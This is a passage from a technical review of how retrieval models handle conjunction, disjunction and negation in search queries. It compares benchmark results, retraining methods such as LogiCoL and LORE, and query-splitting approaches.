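| A and B but not C | 0.122 |
| A and B | 0.092 |
| A and B and C | 0.086 |

F1 scores were lower for conjunction than for exclusion, but Malaviya and colleagues caution that the scores are not strictly comparable, because the query patterns also differ in their categories and in the number of correct answers. In a sample of cases where the retriever had ranked a wrong document above a correct one for an "A and B" query, 64% of the wrong documents met one of the two conditions. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the models treat "and" like "or". For "A but not B", 59% of the wrong documents were ones the query excluded.

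On ExcluIR, BM25 ranked the wanted document above the excluded one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Embedding retrievers not trained on ExcluIR did so 54% to 69% of the time. GTR, one of the better ones, did so 68% of the time but ranked the excluded document first in the whole collection for a quarter of the queries.

GTR got that score after training on Natural Questions, but only 57% after training on HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of Natural Questions. A simpler possible explanation is that training on HotpotQA rewards a retriever for returning both documents of a pair, because each question has two correct documents. ExcluIR's pairs also come from HotpotQA, but it requires the retriever to distinguish between the two documents.

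A less expected result in BoolQuestions is that stronger retrievers returned more passages that violate an exclusion on Wikipedia. The table lists six of the seven models tested on Wikipedia. Its last column covers "or" questions, where the wrong passages come from the same article as the correct ones but do not violate an exclusion.

| Retriever | Mean reciprocal rank, "not" questions | Violating passages found in the top ten, "not" questions | Wrong passages found in the top ten, "or" questions |
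|---|---|---|---|
| distilbert-base-v1 | 0.18 | 32% | 14% |
| DPR | 0.24 | 46% | 23% |
| stella-en-1.5B-v5 | 0.31 | 54% | 22% |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.43 | 89% | 48% |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.45 | 88% | 39% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.52 | 89% | 57% |

Wrong passages also became more common for "or" questions, so the likely cause is better topic matching. A stronger retriever is better at finding the right article, and its top ten then includes both the passages the user wants and the ones the user excluded. The measure ignores order within the top ten, so it does not show that stronger retrievers favor the wrong passages. They also rank the correct ones higher. In RAG, though, all ten passages may go into the prompt, in which case a better retriever gives the language model more material that the user ruled out.

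The pattern did not hold on MS MARCO, where violating passages made up 33% to 57% of the top ten, depending on the model. The model that ranked correct passages highest, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, was in the middle at 41%.

ComLQ allows a closer comparison between conjunction and exclusion because it has queries with two positive conditions and queries with one positive and one negated condition. The embedding retriever BGE had an nDCG@10 of 0.60 on the first kind and 0.38 on the second. BM25, which does not use embeddings, had a similar drop, from 0.64 to 0.39, which suggests that the cause is not specific to embeddings.

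Xu and colleagues also introduced a score for how well the top 100 results satisfy a negated condition. Retrievers scored 23% to 38%, but the scale is logarithmic, which makes these values hard to interpret. Inverting the formula gives very roughly 34 passages that violate the condition in the top 100 for a score of 23%, and 16 for a score of 38%. The best retrievers on this measure used GPT-4o to expand the query before searching, but the expanded versions of the Spielberg query still contained "American", so they continued to match passages about Americans.

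### Newer retrievers on QUEST

Degenhart and colleagues compared the main types of retriever under the same conditions and included four methods designed for complex queries. ReasonIR is an embedding retriever trained on synthetic reasoning questions. Search-R1 is a language model that reformulates the query several times and searches with BM25. LogiCoL is a small embedding retriever retrained on groups of logically related queries. The fourth method adds and subtracts SPLADE vectors to imitate the logical operators. Only LogiCoL had been trained on QUEST-style data.

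The table gives Recall@100. The last two columns are for LIMIT, whose questions each set one condition, and for LIMIT+, which combines such conditions.

| Method | QUEST | LIMIT | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.197 | 0.964 | 0.837 |
| Search-R1 with BM25 | 0.228 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 0.294 | 0.930 | 0.733 |
| SPLADE (learned sparse) | 0.393 | 0.810 | 0.614 |
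| SPLADE with vector arithmetic | 0.289 | 0.810 | 0.368 |
| GritLM-7B (embedding) | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 0.384 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| ReasonIR-8B (embedding) | 0.364 | 0.089 | 0.130 |
| Contriever (embedding) | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| LogiCoL (embedding) | 0.419 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On QUEST, the best embedding retrievers found more than twice as many correct entities as BM25, but fewer than half of the total. Training for reasoning gave no clear advantage, since ReasonIR scored lower than the general-purpose GritLM and Qwen3. Search-R1 barely improved on BM25. Degenhart and colleagues point out that Search-R1's training rewarded finding a single correct answer, while QUEST requires a complete set.

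Newer models have not clearly improved on the first results. In 2023, an embedding retriever that Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned on QUEST reached a Recall@100 of 0.476, higher than any model in the 2026 study. But it had every correct entity in its top 100 for only 14% of queries.

Degenhart and colleagues also used an extended version of QUEST, which combines the same basic conditions with different operators. Recall@100 roughly halved, to 0.21 for GritLM and 0.22 for LogiCoL. They interpret this as sensitivity to how the constraints are expressed, but larger sets of correct answers may explain part of the drop. Contriever's Recall@5 fell by 61%, from 0.036 to 0.014, while its nDCG@5 fell only from 0.052 to 0.050. This would be expected if its top five results were about as good as before but contained a smaller share of the correct answers because there were more of them.

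### Operators and number of conditions

The breakdown by operator matches the 2023 results. Most models did better on single conditions and on "or" than on "and" or "but not". LogiCoL's nDCG@20 was 0.39 for single conditions, 0.17 for "A but not B", 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.13 for "A and B and C". Vector arithmetic raised SPLADE's score on "A but not B" from 0.10 to 0.19. However, with it, SPLADE scored only 0.06 on "A and B" and 0.02 on "A and B and C".

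These figures also show that much of the difficulty has nothing to do with logic. Single-condition QUEST queries have no operator to misread, yet LogiCoL scores only 0.39 on them. Some of the shortfall must come from the difficulty of recognizing that a page meets a condition, which can take background knowledge. In QUEST, about 30% of the correct entities have pages that support the query only partially. Missing labels account for another part of the shortfall.

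Scores also fall as conditions are added. GritLM's nDCG@20 on QUEST went from about 0.35 with one condition to about 0.13 with three, and Degenhart and colleagues call the number of conditions a primary driver of difficulty. But only the averages for two and three conditions include "and" and "but not" queries, so they mix the effect of the operator with the effect of the number of conditions. In the 2023 F1 scores, which separate these effects, going from A to "A or B or C" did not lower the score, and going from "A and B" to "A and B and C" lowered it only from 0.092 to 0.086. The large drop came from the first "and", so in that system, at least, the operator mattered much more than the number of conditions.

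### LIMIT+ and its missing control

Degenhart and colleagues built LIMIT+ to leave less room for semantic shortcuts than QUEST does. It uses LIMIT's invented people and the 1,848 things they like, and combines these likes in the same seven patterns as QUEST, with 100 queries for each pattern. One query is "Who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams?" Each profile lists all of a person's likes, so a program can compute the exact set of correct answers, without the missing labels that affect QUEST.

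On LIMIT+, the order of the methods nearly reversed. BM25 had the highest Recall@100, at 0.84, followed closely by Search-R1, which also searches with BM25. Late interaction reached 0.73, and no embedding retriever exceeded 0.13. LogiCoL, which had tied for first on QUEST, came last with 0.02. The study's abstract gives 0.96 for BM25 on LIMIT+, but its results table lists that figure for the one-condition queries of LIMIT.

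Degenhart and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress on QUEST comes from semantic associations rather than from enforcing the conditions. The one-condition results weaken that argument. LogiCoL found 1.5% of the correct profiles on one-condition queries and 1.7% on logical queries. ReasonIR did slightly better on the logical queries, and GritLM scored about the same on both. These models cannot reliably find a person who likes one given thing, so their scores on combinations of likes are almost no evidence of how they handle "and" or "not". Dilution or unfamiliar text, the causes proposed for LIMIT itself, could explain the failure equally well.

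LIMIT+ is more informative about methods that can find single items. The late-interaction score fell from 0.93 to 0.73 when the queries became logical, and the SPLADE score fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The size of the correct sets partly explains these drops. The 0.93 is also uncertain, because it is far above the 0.548 that Degenhart and colleagues cite from earlier work for the same late-interaction model. They attribute the gap to differences in data handling and scoring.

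### How BM25 succeeds without "not"

BM25 succeeds on LIMIT+ even though it cannot subtract from a document's score. It can handle conjunctions because it adds the scores of matching terms, so a profile that lists both A and B usually outranks a profile that lists only one.

For exclusions, the explanation is that few profiles compete. Degenhart and colleagues report that "A but not B" queries have one correct profile on average, and they discarded queries with none, so practically all must have exactly one. Very few people must therefore like Thin Mints, unless nearly everyone who likes them also likes the Rams. That much overlap is unlikely for a popular item, because each profile lists fewer than 50 of the 1,848 items.

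BM25 gives rare words a high weight, so every profile with "Thin Mints" ranks near the top, whether or not it also lists the Rams. A profile with both scores higher than the correct one, which doesn't list the Rams. But if only one or two profiles list both, the correct one still makes the top 100, and Recall@100 is perfect. Even nDCG, which accounts for rank, only falls to 0.63 when a single violating profile ranks first and the correct one second.

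The pattern "A and B but not C" has the opposite imbalance, with an average of 128 correct profiles. Each person likes only a small fraction of the 1,848 things, so adding "but not C" typically removes few of the people who like both A and B. A retriever that ignored the exclusion would therefore return mostly correct profiles. These queries also limit every retriever's recall, because 100 results can include at most 78% of 128 correct profiles.

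QUEST is a much harder test of exclusion than LIMIT+. For "A but not B", Malaviya and colleagues chose categories so that A had more than 50 members and the correct set had no more than 20. At least 31 members of A are therefore also in B, so a retriever that ignores "not" has more wrong candidates than correct ones. A fairer version of LIMIT+ would have similar numbers of correct and violating profiles for each pattern.

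On LIMIT+, plain SPLADE had an nDCG@20 of 0.17 for "A but not B" queries, and subtracting the excluded condition's vector raised this to 0.37. The document vectors were the same, so the gain came entirely from handling "not" differently in the query vector. The same method scored only 0.09 on "A and B", and its Recall@100 over all query patterns was well below that of plain SPLADE.

### Re-ranking with every correct document present

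Degenhart and colleagues then tested whether slower models could recognize the correct documents if a search had already found them. For each query, they combined all the correct documents with ten incorrect ones, the five that BM25 ranked highest and five from the bottom of its list. A language model rated each document from 0 to 4 for relevance to the query.

| Re-ranker | nDCG@5 on QUEST | nDCG@5 on LIMIT+ |
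|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.889 | 0.970 |
| OrLog (checks conditions separately) | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.858 |
| MonoT5 (cross-encoder) | 0.155 | 0.033 |

Degenhart and colleagues conclude from this that the bottleneck is finding the candidates rather than judging them. The language models' scores support the view that a model can check the conditions when it reads the query and document together. But the task is far easier than real re-ranking, because all the correct documents are guaranteed to be present.

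An average QUEST query has about ten correct entities, so roughly half of the candidates in this test are correct, and a random order would score about 0.5. In a real search, the best retriever's top 100 would contain about four correct entities and 96 wrong ones, many of them near misses. A re-ranker would have to reject far more wrong entities than in this test, and it could not recover the six or so correct ones that the retriever missed.

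The sizes of the correct sets distort the LIMIT+ scores even more. A random order has an expected nDCG@5 of 0.93 when 128 of 138 candidates are correct, but only 0.27 when one of 11 is. A score of 0.97 is still impressive on queries with few correct profiles, but GPT-OSS's 0.97 is an average over all the patterns, so it doesn't show how much came from queries on which almost any order scores well.

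MonoT5's result looks like an error. Randomly ordering candidates that include ten wrong documents gives an expected nDCG@5 of at least 0.27, however many correct ones there are, but MonoT5 scored 0.155 and 0.033. Degenhart and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity, but a model that merely could not process the conditions should score near chance. Models of the same family ranked the wanted document first in 66% to 71% of ExcluIR's pairs, well above chance. A reversed sort order would explain the low scores, although a strong tendency to rank near misses highly could also contribute.

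The 2023 QUEST system is a more realistic test of the two stages together, though its second model is much weaker. Its retriever included 47.6% of the correct entities in its 100 candidates. The second model accepted 36.8% of all correct entities, but only 16.5% of the entities it accepted were correct. Running GPT-OSS on the same kind of candidate list would show how many of the second model's errors a modern language model can avoid.

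### How common such queries are

There seem to be no published figures on how often people or AI agents search with "and", "or" or "not" in this sense. Degenhart and colleagues expect such queries to become more frequent as people do more specialized research and as agents rewrite requests into several logical steps. Malaviya and colleagues describe them as rare in the query distributions behind existing datasets. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o classed over 93% of the queries in existing benchmarks as simple, but researchers chose those queries for testing, and "simple" there includes questions that take several steps.

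Logs of human searches may also understate how often people want to exclude something. According to *NevIR*, most users seem to avoid negation in search engines such as Google, perhaps because they have learned that it works badly, though this observation is anecdotal.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed chatbot histories donated by 613 users. Almost all the queries that the chatbots sent to search engines had fewer than 10 to 15 terms, compared with two to four for a typical human query. Longer queries can include more conditions, but length alone does not show whether a query contains any.

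In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a research search service, between June and December 2025. The service uses embedding retrieval, so any logical queries among those requests would have been subject to the problems described here. Fact-seeking sessions made up 89% of the sample classified by purpose, and their queries averaged 7.6 words, close to QUEST's 8.6 and much shorter than the averages of about 20 in ComLQ and 22 in ExcluIR.

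Ning and colleagues also labelled each step from one query to the next, and one label covers steps where an agent narrows its search by adding constraints. The label does not distinguish "and" from "not", and because it describes changes between queries, it misses conditions that were already in the first query. But they released the anonymized logs, so other researchers could count the operators directly.

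## What retraining shows about the cause

If inadequate training is the main cause of the failures, suitable retraining should help, even with types of logical query that are missing from the new training data. How much the training has to change depends on what information the vectors already contain.

### Whether the vector already registers the operator

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LOGICOL*, compared a retriever's scores for pairs of queries such as "Films that are set in Libya and Tunisia" and "Films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film satisfies both, yet the two queries' scores for the top-ranked documents had a correlation of 0.88. For "A and B and C" against "A and B but not C", the correlation was 0.64. Changing the operator had little effect on the scores. But "not" may still change the query's vector in the right way, only too weakly to change the ranking, as often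 happened on *NevIR*.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked for such a response in CLIP, a model that encodes images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They ranked photographs by similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object, and the two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They then split the vector for "no X" into a part that points along the vector for "a X" and a remainder, and multiplied the remainder by a factor λ:

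$$t_\lambda=t_{\text{object}}+\lambda\,t_{\text{rest}}$$

With ordinary scoring (λ = 1), a photograph without the object outscored one with it only 12% of the time. Increasing λ raised this to about 66%. The step from "X" to "not X" also pointed in a similar direction for different objects (average cosine 0.62), and ranking photographs by that direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.70. CLIP's vectors therefore encode "not", but the object's name affects the score much more. For "neither A nor B", however, the remainder favored photographs that contained the objects, so amplifying it could not help.

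CLIP has the same design as a text retriever, with separate encoders and one vector per item, so the mechanism could well be the same. The numbers are less likely to carry over to text. Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so CLIP gets little training on absence, and a photograph has no words like "except" for a query to match. The experiment also covers only one or two everyday objects per query.

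Similar evidence comes from text. On NevIR, subtracting the score for the opposite query roughly doubled the success rate of two embedding retrievers without any training. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found single dimensions of BERT's vectors that almost perfectly separate sentences from their negations. Such a dimension may show only that a sentence contains a negation, not what it negates. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP's text encoder represents negation better in its middle layers than in its late ones, so some of the information may be lost before the final vector.

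Alshehri and colleagues doubt that retraining can solve the problem. They tested five versions of CLIP that other teams had fine-tuned on negated captions or other hard negatives. When the query was "no X", photographs without the object outscored those with it only 9% to 19% of the time, compared with 11% for the original CLIP. But the same five versions chose the right caption for a given photograph, such as "bicycle" or "no bicycle", 66% to 77% of the time, up from 58% for the original. Training had strengthened the response to negation, but not enough to reverse a ranking of images. Retraining has worked better for text retrievers.

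### Putting related queries in the same batch

LogiCoL, a training method proposed by Shen and colleagues, groups related queries into the same training batches. Only 4% of queries in QUEST's training set share a condition with another query, so a random batch will almost never contain both "orchids of Malaysia and Thailand" and "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand". Shen and colleagues added queries that join the same conditions with other operators, and computed the correct answers with set operations. Training worked best with a roughly equal mix of grouped and randomly chosen queries.

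They also added two terms to the contrastive loss. One applies to pairs of queries that cannot share a correct result, such as "Orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "Orchids of Thailand". For each query, the method converts the similarities to all documents in the batch into shares that add up to 1, written *s*₁ and *s*₂. The loss term is

$$L_E=\max\left(\gamma_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(s_1\|s_2)+\mathrm{KL}(s_2\|s_1)\right],\,0\right)$$

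KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical shares and grows as the difference between them increases. The margin γ<sub>e</sub> is 0.2. In a batch of two documents, shares of 60:40 for one query and 40:60 for the other give a divergence of 0.08, which is below the margin, so the model receives a penalty. Shares of 70:30 and 30:70 give 0.34 and no penalty.

The other term applies when every correct result for one query is also correct for another, as with "A and B" and "A". It penalizes the model if a document's similarity to the narrower query *q*₁ is too high compared with its similarity to the broader query *q*₂:

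$$L_S=\sum_d\max\left(\log \mathrm{sim}(q_1,d)-\log \mathrm{sim}(q_2,d)+\gamma_s,\,0\right)$$

Neither term depends on which documents are correct. The model learns that from the ordinary contrastive loss.

Shen and colleagues trained four encoders with LogiCoL and, for comparison, with ordinary contrastive training on QUEST. The table gives Recall@100 on an extended QUEST test set, averaged over the four encoders.

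| Query type | Ordinary fine-tuning | LogiCoL |
|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 25.5% | 27.4% |
| Conjunction | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| Exclusion | 16.8% | 20.1% |
| Disjunction | 13.0% | 12.5% |

Conjunction and exclusion queries gained the most, but only 1 to 2 points more than queries with no operator. LogiCoL had a much larger effect on the correlations between scores, which fell from 0.88 to 0.13 and from 0.64 to −0.29. The model had learned to treat the two queries in a pair very differently, but had improved much less at finding the documents that match each one. The share of exclusion queries on which the excluded documents had a better average rank than the correct ones also fell, by more than 20% with every encoder.

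Grouping related queries in the same batch helped more than the added loss terms. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, raising the encoder E5's Recall@100 on the original QUEST test from 31.0% to 40.0%. Adding the new queries in random batches left it at 39.9%, mixing in groups of related queries raised it to 41.7%, and adding the loss terms brought it to 42.1%. The extra logical queries helped only when the model had to tell related ones apart within a batch, which supports the view that ordinary training does too little to make models learn the operators.

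### Exclusion improves but conjunction does not

Gains on QUEST may partly reflect memorized answers. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025), in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*, found that QUEST's training and test queries overlap. For example, one training query asks for books about monarchs but not France, and one test query asks for books about monarchs that don't include Napoleon. The correct answers to these two queries overlap by 75%.

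Krasakis and colleagues therefore trained the embedding retriever Contriever on queries about films and books and tested it on queries about plants and animals. They trained one version on single-condition queries only and another with logical queries added. The table gives the nDCG of both versions.

| Query type | Single-condition training | Logical queries added |
|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 0.289 | 0.311 |
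| Disjunction | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Exclusion | 0.154 | 0.251 |
| Conjunction | 0.088 | 0.081 |

Training on logical queries improved performance on exclusion queries by more than 60%, even for unfamiliar types of entity, but did not improve performance on conjunction queries. SPLADE showed the same pattern.

Logical training taught SPLADE to ignore the excluded word in a query for books about monarchs but not about European monarchs. Before training, "european" had a weight of 1.02, about the same as "book". Afterwards, its weight was 0, so the word no longer raised the scores of passages that violated the exclusion, but it did not lower them either. Krasakis and colleagues did nearly as well without any logical training by dropping the exclusion from the query, which gave SPLADE an nDCG of 0.233, compared with 0.240 for the full query after training.

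In the two-dimensional tulip example, ignoring the exclusion means moving the query vector from (0.71, 0.71) to (1, 0). The daffodil passage then ranks first with a score of 1, but the tulip passage still scores 0.71. Contriever may have learned the same shortcut, but we cannot see this directly in its vectors because their dimensions do not correspond to words.

SPLADE's weights are never negative, so it can ignore a word but cannot penalize documents that contain it. Krasakis and colleagues built a version that allows negative weights and trained both versions on NevIR. The original scored 23.1% and the new one 42.7%, almost the same as Contriever's 42.9%. The lack of negative weights was therefore the obstacle, and more data would probably not have removed it. Embedding retrievers do not have this restriction.

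Missing examples are less likely to explain the lack of progress on conjunction. Krasakis and colleagues also gave Contriever hard negatives that met only one of a query's two conditions, and its nDCG on conjunctions stayed at 0.081. The cause is probably how documents are scored. The encoder can handle an exclusion by lowering or reversing one component of the query vector. A conjunction requires a document to match both conditions, but a dot product adds up the evidence, so a very strong match on one can make up for a weak match on the other. Alshehri and colleagues saw this in CLIP, where scores for "A and B" followed the average of the two objects' scores more closely than the lower of the two.

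LogiCoL improved results on conjunction queries by almost 4 points, but it was tested on the same kinds of entity it had trained on. Training it on films and books and testing it on plants and animals would show whether the gains from its batches carry over to new kinds of entity, as those from hard negatives did not. In the one test on unfamiliar material, a comparison by Degenhart and colleagues, LogiCoL came last on LIMIT+. That result is discouraging but hard to interpret, because LogiCoL failed there even on queries with a single condition.

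### Training a query encoder to discount distractors

LORE, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on queries with distracting content, retrains only the query encoder and leaves the passage vectors unchanged. A developer can therefore keep an existing index, and any gain comes from moving the query vectors among the existing passage vectors.

The training data sort passages into three tiers. *P* holds passages that answer the query, *N*₁ holds the distractors whose content a language model wove into the query, and *N*₂ holds other irrelevant passages. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the cosine similarity between the query and passage *k*, each correct passage gets the probability

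$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_k/\tau}+\beta\sum_{i\in N_1}e^{s_i/\tau}+\alpha\sum_{j\in N_2}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

and the loss is the average of −log *p*<sub>k</sub> over the correct passages. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.05, α to 1 and β to 3, so a distractor counts three times as much as another irrelevant passage with the same similarity. This is equivalent to adding τ log 3, or about 0.055, to the distractor's cosine. Other correct passages do not appear in the denominator, so the model is not penalized for ranking them high.

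The table gives results for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on rewritten queries. Each cell shows the percentage of correct passages in the top three, followed by the percentage of distractors.

| Dataset | Before training | Ordinary InfoNCE | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 47 / 84 | 52 / 82 | 69 / 20 |
| HotpotQA | 34 / 70 | 60 / 51 | 65 / 24 |
| MuSiQue | 40 / 84 | 54 / 70 | 59 / 37 |

On MS MARCO, LORE found as many correct passages for rewritten queries as for the originals, so the added material no longer hurt retrieval. It placed 20% of the distractors in the top three, compared with the roughly 30% expected if about ten candidates per query were ordered at random. Although only the MS MARCO training queries included rewrites, the skill carried over to questions from the other two datasets. LORE also performed about as well as InfoNCE on the original queries.

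It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the InfoNCE model was trained on the rewritten queries. If it was trained only on the originals, much of the gap could come from the data. The same procedure also produced the training and test rewrites, so the encoder may have learned to recognize how a language model inserts an aside.

LORE's results show that the right training can stop a query vector from moving toward every topic the query mentions. That should help with queries like "other than tulips", but the study did not test exclusion. LORE also claims in its abstract that generated answers improve, but its tables report only retrieval results.

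### Whether gains transfer between kinds of negation

Training on NevIR improves scores on NevIR. When Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on its 948 training pairs, the embedding retriever multi-qa-mpnet improved from 11% to 50%, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-base improved from 35% to 71%.

Van den Elsen and colleagues then tested whether the gains from training on NevIR carried over to ExcluIR, and vice versa. The gains did not transfer in either direction for the embedding retriever, the late-interaction model ColBERT or a re-ranker based on Mistral 7B. Only MonoT5-base improved in both directions. The researchers attribute this to its size and its ability to read the query and passage together. But the Mistral re-ranker also reads them together and has about 30 times as many parameters, so neither property is enough to explain the transfer.

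Training on NevIR and ExcluIR together gave every model its best or nearly best score on each dataset. A single-vector retriever can therefore handle both tasks, but training on one does not teach it the other. This fits the difference between the tasks, since NevIR mostly tests negation in passages and ExcluIR tests exclusion in queries.

Fine-tuning on one dataset improves results on another more when the two are similar. Petcu and colleagues fine-tuned multi-qa-mpnet on their synthetic pairs, which cover many types of negation, and the model scored 40% on NevIR, which it had not been trained on. But those pairs follow NevIR's format of two queries and two passages, so the model may have learned the format as well as the negation.

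In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used data much further from either benchmark, with no search queries. For each of 31,000 sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote negated versions and hedged versions, which express doubt. Training moves the embedding of "I will go to school" closer to that of "I will probably go to school" and away from that of "I will not go to school". After training on 248,000 such triples, the embedding model MPNet's score rose from 8.1% to 40.6% on NevIR and from 69.3% to 73.1% on ExcluIR. The gain on ExcluIR may be smaller because the data includes negation by "not", "nobody", prefixes and antonyms, but no exclusions such as "other than".

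These gains are the best evidence that an embedding model can learn something general about negation. The choice of training data matters a lot. NegMPNet, which another team fine-tuned from the same MPNet model on 80,000 sentence pairs from negation datasets, scored only 18.1% on NevIR and 46.8% on ExcluIR, slightly below chance. The amount of data cannot fully explain the difference, because Truong and colleagues saw large gains with just 10,000 of their triples.

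### The cost to ordinary retrieval

Truong and colleagues' model became worse at general search. Its average score on the retrieval tasks of MTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, fell from 43.1 to 35.8. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* argues that this kind of loss is inherent in single-vector models.

The study trained two models for the same length of time. Model A trained on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions. Model B trained on a similar number of those examples plus 23,857 pairs of sentences with similar wording but different meanings, which made up 19% of its data. The sentences in each pair differed by an edit that added or moved a negation, changed who did what to whom, or reversed a spatial relation. The table shows nDCG@10 on NanoBEIR, a small version of the BEIR search benchmark, which neither model had trained on.

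| Encoder | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, Model B became clearly better at distinguishing a sentence from a version with a changed negation or a reversed spatial relation. It improved less on changes of role or word order, such as "the dog bit the man" versus "the man bit the dog".

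The theoretical argument for a built-in trade-off is that the vector for a combination of concepts must stay close to the vectors for its parts, which leaves little room to separate combinations that share the same parts. But this argument is about maintaining a fixed cosine gap between paraphrases and edited sentences, and a correct ranking doesn't require a fixed gap.

The results do not suggest that too few dimensions caused the losses. GTE-ModernBERT-base lost more than four times as much as the other three encoders, although it has 768 dimensions, twice as many as they do. If dimensions were the limit, it should have lost the least.

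The training recipe offers a simpler explanation. In each training example, the original sentence was both the query and the correct match, and the edited sentence was the incorrect match. A sentence's cosine with itself is already 1, so these examples push similarly worded sentences apart without teaching the encoder which sentences should be close. At the study's temperature of 0.1, an edited sentence with a cosine of 0.95 to the original adds about 0.47 to the loss, and this penalty becomes negligible only when the cosine falls to around 0.5. An encoder can reduce the loss by becoming more sensitive to small changes in wording in general, which harms search. A better recipe would include paraphrases that have to stay close despite different wording.

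Other studies also suggest that the cost depends on the recipe:

- NegMPNet lost about as much on MTEB retrieval as Truong and colleagues' model but gained far less on NevIR. In Truong and colleagues' experiments, training only on hedged sentences even raised the general score slightly above that of the original MPNet.
- *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) fine-tuned MPNet to match terms with their definitions. AUROC on a negation test rose from 0.47 to 0.98, while the share of noun-phrase paraphrases it found in the top ten fell only from 70% to 66%. The number of dimensions in effective use stayed at 247, so the training had rearranged the vectors without using more of the available space.
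- Two studies outside text retrieval found little or no cost. *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026) added a loss that separates captions from their negations, and retrieval with the original captions stayed about the same. In *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), the fine-tuning method with the larger gain on negated queries also had the smaller loss on positive ones.

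Some of the damage is ordinary forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it trains on a narrow new task. Petcu and colleagues found that multi-qa-mpnet's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell from 0.35 after one epoch of training on NevIR to 0.06 after 20. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the model had begun to rank passages about other famous people above passages about the person in the query. When they chose the stopping point by the average of the NevIR and MS MARCO scores instead of by NevIR alone, the model kept an MS MARCO score of 0.20 and lost only about 1 point on NevIR.

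Retraining also lowered the cross-encoder's score on MS MARCO. MonoT5-base scored 0.16 on MS MARCO when the stopping point for training was chosen by NevIR score alone, and 0.30 when it was chosen using both scores, with no loss on NevIR. Because the cross-encoder does not compress a passage into one vector, that compression cannot be the only cause of the drop.

GritLM, a single-vector model, was also among the best embedding retrievers on NevIR and QUEST. It is far larger than MPNet, so it may be easier for a large model to both handle negation and retrieve well.

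The gains from training are stronger evidence of an architectural limit than its side effects are. After training on the same NevIR pairs, multi-qa-mpnet stopped at about 50%, while MonoT5-base reached 71% and the Mistral re-ranker 78%. The two higher-scoring models are also larger, so size may account for part of the gap.

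## Splitting the query and checking conditions separately

Some methods leave the encoder unchanged and handle the logic outside it. A language model splits the query into its conditions, the encoder processes each condition as a simple query, and a formula combines the results. If this works where the full query fails, the passage vectors must already contain the necessary information, and the problem is how the encoder represents a phrase like "other than tulips" in the query vector.

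### Scoring each condition

Faltings, Wei and Bao (2025), in *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning*, describe the basic procedure. A language model, Llama 3 70B, rewrites the query using the operators AND, OR and NOT. The tulip query would become "flowers that grow in the Netherlands" AND NOT "tulips". The encoder embeds each quoted phrase separately, and the method computes the phrase's cosine with each passage. It then combines two cosines *x* and *y* by these rules:

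$$x\ \text{AND}\ y = xy,\qquad x\ \text{OR}\ y = x+y,\qquad \text{NOT}\ x = 1-x$$

Some made-up cosines show the effect on the tulip query:

| Passage | Cosine with "flowers that grow in the Netherlands" | Cosine with "tulips" | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch daffodils | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 |
| Dutch tulips | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.12 |
| Accounting degrees | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 |

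The daffodil passage correctly ranks first, but this depends on the scale of the cosines. If the encoder gave the passage a cosine of 0.70 with "tulips", because both are spring bulbs, its score would drop to 0.24 and the passage on accounting degrees would rank first. The rule for NOT raises a passage's score for being unlike the excluded topic, even if the passage is also unlike the wanted one. Faltings and colleagues noticed a related problem with AND, where one term may get generally higher cosines than another and dominate the ranking. They found no simple way to calibrate the scores.

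They tested all 32 patterns that join three terms with AND or OR and negate any number of them. In a synthetic test, Llama wrote a few matching and non-matching documents for each query. In a more realistic test, Llama wrote questions about topics from existing collections, such as the medical collection NFCorpus, and labelled the documents. The table gives nDCG@10, and its NFCorpus figures are for Nvidia's encoder NV-Embed-V1.

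| Negated terms | Synthetic, whole query | Synthetic, split query | NFCorpus, whole query | NFCorpus, split query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

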